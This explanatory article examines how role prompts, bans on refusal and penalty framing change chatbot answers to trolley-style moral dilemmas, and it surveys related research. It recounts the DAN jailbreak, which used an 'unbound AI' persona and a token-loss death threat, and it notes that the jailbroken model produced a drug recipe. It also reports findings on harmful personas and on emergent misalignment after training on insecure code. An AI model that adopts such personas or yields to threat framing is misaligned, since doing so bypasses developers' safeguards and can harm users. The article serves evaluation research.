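# Role-play and forced-answer prompts in moral dilemma tests of chatbots, and when they count as jailbreaks

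## Moral dilemmas, default answers and the three-part prompt

A moral dilemma is a choice in which every option breaks some moral claim, such as letting five people die or killing one to save them. Researchers put dilemmas to chatbots to find out which claims the models favour, and ordinary users do it out of curiosity. Instead of choosing, the chatbot may set out both sides or say that it has no opinions. People who want a definite answer can get one by giving the model a character to play, forbidding it to decline, and attaching a bad consequence to declining. The same combination appears in some well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what its training or rules would otherwise stop. Anyone who runs or judges such a test therefore has to ask how the prompt affects the answer and whether using it amounts to jailbreaking the model.

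### The runaway trolley

In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. You can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. Should you throw the switch?

The case comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram must steer onto either a track with five men on it or a track with one. Foot compared this with a second case, in which a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for some crime, and the judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices are between five lives and one, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one man and are appalled by the framing. Foot's explanation was that we have a stricter duty not to injure people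 than to help them. The driver injures somebody whichever way he steers, whereas the judge would injure one man to help five others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a bystander at a switch, which is the version above. This change poses a problem for Foot's answer, because a bystander who does nothing injures nobody and only lets five people die. If injuring is so much worse than failing to help, the bystander should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the bystander is still allowed to throw it, but that a surgeon is not allowed to cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients. Philosophers use such cases by holding the numbers fixed, changing one feature, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

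Psychologists borrowed the cases to learn what changes people's judgments. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people to three versions. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% would do so when the side track loops back and the one person's body stops the trolley, and 51% would do so when the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and roughly a third were young men with a college education, so the order deserves more trust than the percentages.

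*Beyond Trolleyology* explains that psychologists conventionally call a choice to sacrifice the one "utilitarian", because it favours the greater number, and a choice not to "deontological", because it keeps to a norm against killing. The labels describe the answer, not how anyone reached it. *Sidetracked by trolleys* objects to the whole method, arguing that these dilemmas are far-fetched, convoluted and a strange place to look for the key to moral judgment in general. The objection applies equally when a chatbot answers.

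Visitors to the website picked one of two pictures, and Awad and colleagues kept only those who had answered all three versions, so the percentages leave out anyone who refused to choose. When a chatbot refuses, the researcher has a written reply and must decide what to do with it.

### How a chatbot comes to have a default answer

Default behaviour is what a model does with a question when the prompt adds no role, rule or pressure. It takes shape in steps.

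A developer first trains the model to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. To do this well, the model has to continue text in the voice of whoever is speaking. At this stage it has no settled answer to the trolley question. Given half a transcript of a philosophy seminar, it might argue for either side, depending on whose turn it was to speak.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant, encouraging some kinds of reply and discouraging others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage as teaching the model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, "the Assistant". This account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is more a way of understanding the evidence than an established mechanism.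 It would explain why a role might change an answer, since the role calls up a character other than the Assistant. Much of a chatbot's caution also comes from post-training. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reported that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT extensively on what not to do, which included expressing controversial opinions.

Whoever deploys the model, such as a company with a tutoring app, can place instructions before the conversation. These instructions are called the system prompt, and users usually do not see them. The user's message comes next. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and writes the assistant's reply a fragment at a time. The choice of each fragment is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a discussion of both sides one time and a decision the next.

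For the trolley question the reply will normally be one of these (the sentences are invented):

- Hedging: "Throwing the switch would save more lives, but it would also kill someone who was in no danger, and thoughtful people disagree about which matters more."
- Refusal: "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions, so I can't tell you what the right choice is."
- Commitment: "I would throw the switch, because one death is less bad than five."

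Two kinds of reply are easy to misclassify, although both commit to an answer. One is a choice to leave the switch alone, which is one of the options. The other is a reply that discusses both sides for three paragraphs, which can look like hedging, and then picks an option.

Developers publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the model's best guess at what to do when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. OpenAI separates these from hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Objectivity is a default, but changing it takes an explicit instruction. Users may steer even the model's point of view within safety limits. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. Neither document determines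 how a particular model will answer a trolley problem. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind it and can teach things nobody intended. Testers therefore have to record a model's default answer themselves rather than look it up.

The default answer also varies between models. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found that GPT-3.5 frequently refused to decide such dilemmas, whereas GPT-4 decided them on plainly utilitarian grounds. An early blog post, *ChatGPT is Secretly a Utilitarian* (2023), reported that ChatGPT gave an even-handed non-answer to the trolley problem when asked directly and a utilitarian answer when the question was disguised. The post treated the second answer as the model's real view, but two conversations cannot show whether the new wording revealed an existing view or produced a different one.

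### Role, ban on refusal, penalty

One way to get past a model's hedging is to disguise the question. The three-part prompt instead keeps the question as it is and changes the conditions under which the model answers.

A role prompt is an instruction to answer as a named character, a member of a profession or a kind of person. For the trolley problem, the role might be the signal controller on duty, for whom deciding is part of the job. The prompt need not mention refusal. Some roles also imply a moral outlook. If the role is a strict utilitarian, the model's choice may show little more than that it can produce a utilitarian's answer.

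A ban on refusal forbids the chatbot from declining, hedging or adding disclaimers. It restricts the form of the reply but doesn't specify which option to pick.

Penalty framing is the threat of a bad consequence if the model declines. The consequence may fall on the model, as with deletion or lost points, or on somebody else. If the prompt includes a claim that a stranger will die unless the model picks an option, the model has to decide whether to give in to a threat as well as how to answer the trolley problem. Foot discussed a similar case, in which a tyrant will torture five people unless we torture one, and the worry that anybody could then make it our duty to do wrong just by threatening something worse.

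A forced-compliance framing combines a ban on refusal with a penalty. Each of the three parts of the prompt can also be used alone. If a tester adds all three at once and the answer changes, the tester won't know which part changed it. Jailbreakers in the winter of 2022–23 happened to add them in stages.

### Do Anything Now

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. In December a college student, whom The Washington Post identifies only as Walker, posted a prompt on Reddit that turned ChatGPT into a persona called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Walker told Getahun (*Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023) that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing and that he meant the persona to be neutral, while other users were making "evil" ones. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user with the first DAN instructions, on 15 December.

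The first DAN prompt instructed ChatGPT to play an AI that had broken free of its rules, and barred any reply saying that DAN could not do something. If the model slipped out of character, the only consequence was that the user would tell it so. The version that Know Your Meme records also required two replies to each question, the normal one and DAN's. These allow only a rough comparison, because the model wrote both with the role instructions already in the prompt.

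Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, which the company did not confirm. They reworded the prompt, producing version 2.0 on 16 December and version 3.0 on 9 January, and the wording grew harsher over time. By February, Walker said, telling ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough.

The Reddit user SessionGloomy introduced the penalty in DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023. Under the game's rules, ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost 4 each time it refused, and would die if it ran out. These tokens were points in the game, not the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Eight refusals would leave 3 tokens, so a ninth would end the game.

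The token count existed only in the text of the conversation, which the model read along with everything else. Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego* reports that ChatGPT, given the prompt and asked how to make crack cocaine, refused. It gave instructions after the reporter typed that it had lost four tokens and was down to 31. The Washington Post called the threat of death at zero tokens empty, since users cannot shut ChatGPT down. Drawing on the computer scientist Luis Ceze, the newspaper explained that the threat worked anyway because the model produces likely next words, and a plausible response to a death threat is to act afraid and comply.

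The coverage overstated how certain it was that the threat made DAN comply. SessionGloomy believed that it scared DAN into submission. But people mostly shared screenshots of successes, and the press accounts don't describe anyone trying the same questions without the token game. A refused request sometimes succeeds on a second try without any threat. Business Insider's next question, about smuggling cocaine into Europe, was refused even after DAN had lost tokens. Reporters at Vice also got refusals in DAN's voice.

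Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* reports a further warning from SessionGloomy that DAN made things up more often than the ordinary ChatGPT and, if prompted, would argue that the Earth is purple. DAN's answers are therefore doubtful evidence of what the model would otherwise say about killing one person to save five.

Know Your Meme records that the Twitter user Justine Moore got DAN to solve the trolley problem. The same persona also produced a drug recipe. The recipe plainly went past ChatGPT's ordinary limits on helping with crime, which were strict enough that, as Metz (2023) reported, it would not explain how to pick a lock. The trolley answer went past a reluctance to take sides. Under OpenAI's present scheme, that reluctance looks much more like a default that a user may change by asking.

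## Recording what the model does before any pressure is applied

A tester needs a baseline record of how a model responds to a dilemma by default before they can say that a prompt such as DAN changed its answer.

The baseline has to record both how often the model picks an option and which one it picks. Suppose a tester asks the plain question 100 times and the model commits to an answer in 40 replies, 30 of them for throwing the switch. Under a three-part prompt, all 100 replies commit, and 60 choose the switch. Among committed replies, support for the switch falls from 75% to 60%. But the totals would be the same if the 40 original commitments stayed as they were and the other 60 replies, formerly hedges and refusals, split evenly. A tester who had discarded the uncommitted replies could easily mistake the drop for a change in the model's moral outlook.

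### Five codes for a reply

Sorting real replies takes a few more categories than commitment, hedging and refusal, because some commitments come with conditions and some replies fail only because they are in the wrong format. The examples below are invented.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Commits | "I would throw the switch." |
| Commits with conditions | "I would throw the switch, as long as the five people really can't get off the track." |
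| Hedges | "If you are a utilitarian you should throw it, and if you think killing is worse than letting die you shouldn't." |
| Declines | "As an AI, I can't make that choice." |
| Unusable format | "Throw it", when the prompt asked for the letter A or B and a program is looking for a letter |

A conditional reply is a commitment if the case as written settles the condition, and a hedge if it doesn't. The trolley case stipulates that the five people cannot get off the track, so a model that would throw the switch on that condition has answered the question. A model that would throw it only if one should be a utilitarian has left the question open, because that is the point in dispute. The conditions are also worth recording because, if pressure turns a "yes, as long as" into an unconditional yes, the commitment rate won't show the change.

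The reply "Throw it" commits to a choice, but the program cannot read it. A person or a judge model (a language model used to sort replies) should read each unusable reply and give it a second code for what it says. A few cannot be coded this way, for instance because they break off before the decision or give both letters.

Counting every reply without a readable choice as a refusal lumps format failures and hedges in with real refusals. Suppose two models each give 60 readable commitments in 100 replies. The first model's other 40 replies are 35 format failures and 5 refusals, while the second model's are all refusals, yet both get a "refusal rate" of 40%. The tester then adds a ban on refusal that also repeats the formatting instructions, and the first model's commitment rate rises to 95%. The ban seems to have overcome the model's reluctance, but in those 35 replies the repeated instructions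 only corrected the format. Hedges cause similar trouble, since a model that has discussed both sides may need only the follow-up question "Which would you choose?" to commit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers' written rules give a tester some idea of what to expect. OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. He notes that they often conflict. He also complains that many of the new worked examples have overdetermined answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in difficult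 cases, which include moral dilemmas.

The Spec gives more detail about how easily each instruction can be overridden. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition still lets users override user-level principles explicitly and lets context alone override guidelines. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of a user who lifts the guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists that edition's rules and puts objectivity at user level, along with presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. A role alone might therefore change the model's tone but not its neutrality, which should require an explicit request such as "pick one" to override.

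When a user faces a real decision, OpenAI wants the model to point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without substituting its own judgment for the user's. OpenAI gives a related reason for having models follow a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

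The October edition includes a rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. The rule is about actions, so it shouldn't stop a model from answering a hypothetical question about a trolley. But a tester who gives the model a software tool that operates a simulated switch is running a different test and needs a separate baseline for it.

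Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as centred on character and virtue, and thinks the October update has, if anything, widened the gap. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If asked directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one, which differs from saying "As an AI, I don't have opinions". They prefer that it decline openly rather than give a deliberately vague answer, and they consider it over-cautious to refuse to engage with hypotheticals or fiction.

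Under the constitution, Claude can also play a role as an actor would, keeping its own values, but should resist role-play, hypotheticals or persistent pressure meant to destabilise those values. A plain trolley question is therefore welcome, and so in principle is one that casts Claude as a signal controller. Threatening Claude if it declines to answer is closer to the pressure Anthropic wants it to withstand. OpenAI's scheme depends on who gives the instruction and how explicitly, whereas Anthropic's depends more on the purpose of the role or pressure.

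*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are now old. OpenAI's models tended to do better on the rules most relevant here, on avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions. OpenAI has since built its own tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes these tests as part of bringing the models closer to the Spec.

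### Format failures and retries

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested 85 models on 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two people or groups. The versions varied the number of people and their age, gender, fitness and social status. A valid reply had a section of reasoning and a decision given only as the letter A or B. When a model refused or missed the format, the researchers asked again, for up to ten attempts in total.

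Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average. Failures were more often due to formatting than to refusal, and Samway and colleagues had the anecdotal impression that many apparent refusals were also formatting problems. It was much harder to get answers from some models than from others, and small differences in the prompt could affect the response rate fairly strongly.

An average of fewer than two attempts is weak evidence that a model is almost always willing to answer. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of producing a valid reply, the average number of attempts is about 1/*p*, so a model that gave a valid reply only slightly more than half the time would still average fewer than two. Retrying also hides failures. The chance of getting at least one valid reply in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 97% even when *p* is only 0.3, so a model that fails seven times out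 of ten still ends up with an almost complete set of decisions. This did no harm to a study that needed reasoning to analyse, and the paper charts how the response rate built up with each attempt, but a baseline should be based on the first attempt.

The study also shows why the baseline and the pressured prompt need the same format. Half of the conditions asked for reasoning before the decision, and half asked for the decision first. At first the models reasoned first even when asked to decide first, apparently because the prompt called the reasoning section a "scratchpad", so the researchers renamed it. The order then affected the choices. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group and 0 means never doing so, the models averaged 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. If the baseline had used one order and a role prompt the other, the tester might have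 attributed the difference to the role.

Strictly speaking, none of these replies shows default behaviour, because a prompt that accepts only A or B is already a forced choice. In one published example, a model had to choose whether to save two homeless people or two executives. It wrote that a coin flip would be morally preferable but that it had no true random mechanism, and then chose to save the homeless people. In an open conversation, the model might well have proposed the coin flip without choosing either pair.

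### Offering a coin flip

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested letting models choose a coin flip. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a series of choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients could differ in age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. The 14 pairs came from an earlier study of human participants. Nine pairs differed in only one attribute, and five set attributes against each other, for example by making the younger patient the heavier drinker. Each model completed the series 60 times, for a total of 840 choices. The pairs came in the same order as for the human participants, and the model's previous answers stayed in the conversation.

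In the first round, the only permitted answers were to choose one patient or the other. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not about dependents, where Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. Human participants gave the less popular answer 17% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.24% (two of 840 replies) for Llama 3.3 70B.

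One objection is that a crowd of people will naturally vary more than one model sampled repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating the model as a population. They argue that anyone who deploys a single model and queries it repeatedly will get that model's spread of answers, so this is the spread to compare with human judgment. That is a fair point about deployment, but it doesn't settle whether the models are indecisive, since the choice between two patients can be close for a person or a model that still picks the same one every time.

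The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a third permitted answer, flipping a coin. People chose it throughout the series. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, remained well below the human rate. In case the phrase "flip a coin" was putting the models off, the researchers tried replacing it with four other answers: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models rarely chose the third answer under any wording.

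A further experiment suggests one reason. It compared eight patient profiles with one another, covering every combination of two ages, two drinking habits and two states of health. People generally put age ahead of drinking but would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. If one attribute settles every choice between patients who differ in it, few pairs will be close enough to justify a coin flip.

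Though decisive, the models did not always agree with people. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. On pairs that earlier research had found to divide people, most models repeatedly preferred the patient most people had not chosen.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four openly available models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person and holding back ten for testing. None had chosen the coin flip before training. Afterwards they chose it fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on pairs where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the pairs where the person had flipped. A small amount of training can evidently change how often a model abstains without teaching it when to abstain.

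A tester who borrows this design should give the coin flip its own code. A coin flip is not a refusal, because it is a valid answer in the right format and decides who gets the kidney. The models rarely chose the coin flip, but they might still hedge often in free text, where they can discuss both patients at length without having to select "undecided" from a list.

### Pressing only the models that decline

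Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, used a procedure closer to an ordinary conversation. They asked each model to analyse a dilemma and pressed it for a clear choice only if it had not made one. If it still refused, they recorded a refusal. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

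Several models at first declined to endorse an action, often with disclaimers such as that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution or that the model has no personal preferences. These disclaimers rarely prevented a choice. In the switch case, seven of the eight models chose to divert the trolley, and Mistral's model declined to choose. In the footbridge case, six refused to push the man, Gemini was willing to push him because the numbers were the same, and Mistral's model again declined to choose.

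Mistral's model answered some dilemmas and declined others. It approved of a husband stealing a drug to save his dying wife, and it was willing to leave an elderly grandmother behind when a lifeboat had one person too many. But it would not choose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or to betray the other for a better payoff, and in which nobody dies. The seriousness of the decision evidently doesn't explain which questions it declined. The wording or chance might explain it, and Neuman and colleagues warn against treating a single answer as a permanent belief.

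The design has two weaknesses as a baseline. The table of choices shows each model's final choice but not which models had to be pressed, so it can't be used to work out how often models commit to a choice when asked the plain question. The models were also told to analyse the scenario, which invites discussion of both sides, so some of the initial hedging may have come from the request rather than from reluctance to choose.

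It is fairly clear that the leading models of 2025 mostly chose an option in the classic dilemmas once someone asked them outright to choose, often after a round of disclaimers. GPT-3.5, by contrast, frequently refused. It is much less clear how often the 2025 models would have chosen without that extra request.

The finding may not hold for the models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that GPT-5.6 Sol began rolling out in July and that the Model Spec was revised on 18 August, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October edition followed ten weeks later. Neuman and colleagues point out that even a product that keeps its name can change, because the provider may update the model without notice, route questions differently or alter its refusal policy. A baseline taken in spring is therefore a poor comparison for a pressured test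 run in autumn. The tester should run the baseline and the pressured test close together, and keep the date, the model version, the exact wording and any system prompt with the replies.

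## Assigning a role

Assigning a role can make a model more likely to choose an option, because the character would have to decide. It can also change which option the model picks. A role can have either effect without the other, and some roles make a model less willing to answer.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, measured both effects. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 such scenarios, each with two options, and put them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, first with no role and then with each of 14 roles. They counted an answer as valid only if it clearly chose an option, so the share of valid answers is a commitment rate. These are the rates for some of the roles:

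| Role | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Conservative person | 97.4% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
| Progressive person | 92.5% | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| Very religious person | 89.9% | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Non-religious person | 97.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Person with a PhD | 92.9% | 80.0% | 52.8% |

Eleven of the 14 roles made GPT-4o choose more often and 12 did the same for GPT-3.5, though both models' rates were already close to the maximum. All 14 made Llama 2 choose less often. As a very religious person, Llama 2 chose in only 6% of replies, and those choices may not resemble the ones it would have made in the rest.

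Mentioning an identity in a prompt can be enough to make a chatbot refuse. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 openly available models 15 identities based on gender, race, religion and disability, and asked them to do harmless classification tasks. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused without an identity but refused 13% of the time with one. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with an identity, whereas the later Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever did. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but the Gemma 2 models refused more than the original Gemma models. None of these tasks was a moral dilemma, so the percentages will not apply to dilemma tests, but they are a good reason to count refusals separately for each role.

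### What a role brings with it

A role defined by expertise, such as a signal controller or a triage nurse, gives the character a reason to decide. It specifies little about the character's values, although professions have ethical codes that a model may know. If the role is an identity, such as "a progressive person", the model has to infer moral views from whatever its training text associates with people of that kind, including stereotypes.

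A role that represents a moral theory, such as a strict utilitarian, largely determines the answer. A character without scruples has no reason to hesitate over either option, which should make the chatbot more likely to choose one, but the character also lacks the moral concerns that the dilemma is supposed to bring into conflict. Such characters are also common in jailbreaks.

A tester who wants to find out how willing a model is to choose would do best to assign a role that implies expertise but no obvious moral outlook. Even such a role may influence the model's answers in ways the tester didn't intend.

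### The assistant as one character among many

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats a chatbot's usual manner as itself a character. If that is right, a role prompt calls up a different character. The paper compares the chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre who has not settled on a character in advance. Suppose a chatbot playing Twenty Questions has to think of an object. After several answers the player gives up and asks what the object was, then has the chatbot generate that last reply again. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had not fixed on one at the start. It could reach a trolley verdict in the same way, by working out an answer that suits the character it is playing rather than looking up a view it already holds.

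On this account, a role prompt does not reveal a true self behind the chatbot's usual character. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a jailbroken chatbot's threats show that the model can produce a disagreeable character, and that it is a mistake to take them as evidence of an entity with its own agenda. However, they were writing mainly about models before post-training, and chatbots now undergo much more post-training than they did then. Marks and colleagues apply the idea to post-trained assistants but leave open whether a model might have goals of its own beyond those of the character it is playing.

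Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, averaged its internal activity for each role, and found the direction in which these averages differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, analysts and consultants. When the models answered as themselves, their activity was almost at the consultants' end.

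Lu and colleagues also pushed models along a closely related direction, the "Assistant Axis", by altering their activity while they wrote. They tried this with 50 roles near the assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without a push, the models usually took on the job but still identified as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant's end, it said it was born in São Paulo. The role of signal controller would probably also lie near the assistant's end, so a model given that role may well still answer, "As an AI, I can't make that choice."

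Models are more likely to give harmful answers in roles further from the assistant, but distance is only part of the explanation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers. When prompts assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when asked the same questions without the persona prompt. Pushing the models back towards the assistant substantially reduced the rate.

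A model can also drift from the assistant character without being given a role. Lu and colleagues found that demands for the model to reflect on its own workings caused this drift in long conversations. In one of their examples, a user complains that the model is "still hedging". A tester who presses a hesitant model in those terms may therefore be changing its character as well as asking for a decision.

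### Measuring how much a role changes the answer

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much roles shift moral judgments in general. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists give to people. Its 30 items cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each item, the respondent rates from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a statement such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn".

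The study covered 15 models from six families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama. Each model answered every item ten times in each of 100 roles, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. Most of the roles were ordinary people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to a low 0.1.

They calculated two numbers for each model:

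- Robustness, *R*, is about repetition. Take the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one persona gives to one question, average these deviations over all personas and questions, and divide 1 by the result. A high *R* means that the same character keeps giving the same rating.
- Susceptibility, *S*, is about the role. Average each persona's ten ratings on a question, take the standard deviation of those averages across the personas, and then average over the questions. A high *S* means that different characters give different ratings.

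Suppose three personas' average ratings are 1, 3 and 5 on one question, and 3, 3 and 3 on another. The standard deviation of the averages is 1.63 for the first question and 0 for the second, so *S* is (1.63 + 0)/2, or about 0.82. If a persona's repeated ratings of the same question have a standard deviation of 0.2 on average, *R* is 1/0.2 = 5.

The models differed far more in *R* than in *S*. Since *R* is a reciprocal, the table also gives the average deviation used to calculate it, which is in rating points and can be compared directly with *S*.

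| Model | *R* | Average deviation on repeating (1/*R*) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest *R*, about 33 times that of DeepSeek V3, which had the lowest. Both Claude models were far above the rest, the GPT and Gemini models were in the middle, and the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models were at the bottom. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of *R*. The highest *S* was only 1.6 times the lowest.

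The 33-fold gap is less dramatic than it sounds. DeepSeek V3's ratings varied about as much as they would if one rating in ten were off by a single point for nearly every persona and question. Even for this model, changing the role made more than twice as much difference as asking the same question again. *R* depends heavily on temperature and rises without limit as the temperature approaches zero, so testers can compare values of *R* only at the same temperature.

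Some personas changed the models' moral scores in ways their descriptions gave little reason to expect. With no role, the models' average score for authority was 2.55. It rose to 4.58 for a traditionalist who believes that Christmas should be celebrated only in December and fell to 1.64 for a statistician wary of misinterpreting a certain kind of data analysis, although neither description mentions authority.

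*R* and *S* do not measure willingness to answer. Costa and colleagues repeated a question when the reply did not start with a rating, and they dropped a persona from a model's results if any question still had no valid rating. Anyone testing chatbots on dilemmas would need to report the commitment rate for each role alongside *R* and *S*.

### Pre-training or post-training?

Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training, because it varies by developer and shows no clear relation to model size. This suggests that it comes from choices each company makes late in training. They attribute susceptibility mainly to pre-training because it varies little between companies, which suggests a shared cause such as the large body of text they all use to train their models.

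This is a reasonable guess, but comparing finished models can't separate the effects of different training stages. Models from one company also share much of their pre-training, and the company may run them on the same software. Susceptibility may still be related to model family, which accounted for 54% of its variation. With 15 models in six families, chance alone would produce about 36% on average, so the result doesn't settle whether family has an effect. If every company post-trains its models in much the same way, that could also make susceptibility similar across families.

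Experiments that train a model further and measure it again are a better test. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained two copies each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models, one on insecure computer code and the other on secure code. Training on insecure code is known to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. Both copies of each model then answered the same questionnaire in the same 100 roles.

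Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, and by 60% even after training on secure code. Late training can therefore change robustness a great deal, which fits the first half of the inference but does not prove that late training explains the gap between Claude and Grok. The evidence fits the second half less well. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility in all four models, by between 37% and 112%. Gentler training on bad medical, financial or sports advice raised it by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, and some of those increases were small compared with the margin of error.

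The higher *S* does not necessarily mean that the models played their roles more faithfully, because extreme ratings also widen the gaps between personas. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. *S* can also stay almost the same despite a large change in ratings, as it did when Costa and Vicente trained DeepSeek V3.1 on insecure code and 75% of its ratings became 5. They left this model out of their main analysis because training on secure code had disrupted it almost as badly.

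Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested more directly whether late training can make a model harder to steer. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model towards one side. They then told each model to follow a stated principle, sometimes from the side it was trained towards and sometimes from the other.

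The models soon gave the favoured answer by default. With more training, they also gave it when told to argue from the other side, even on topics that had not come up in training. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the principle, not because they were declining to follow the instruction. Training them only to recognise the match restored much of the lost ability and left their default mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues made the training deliberately one-sided and do not present it as representative of commercial models, but it still shows that pre-training alone does not determine how far a prompt can move a model's values.

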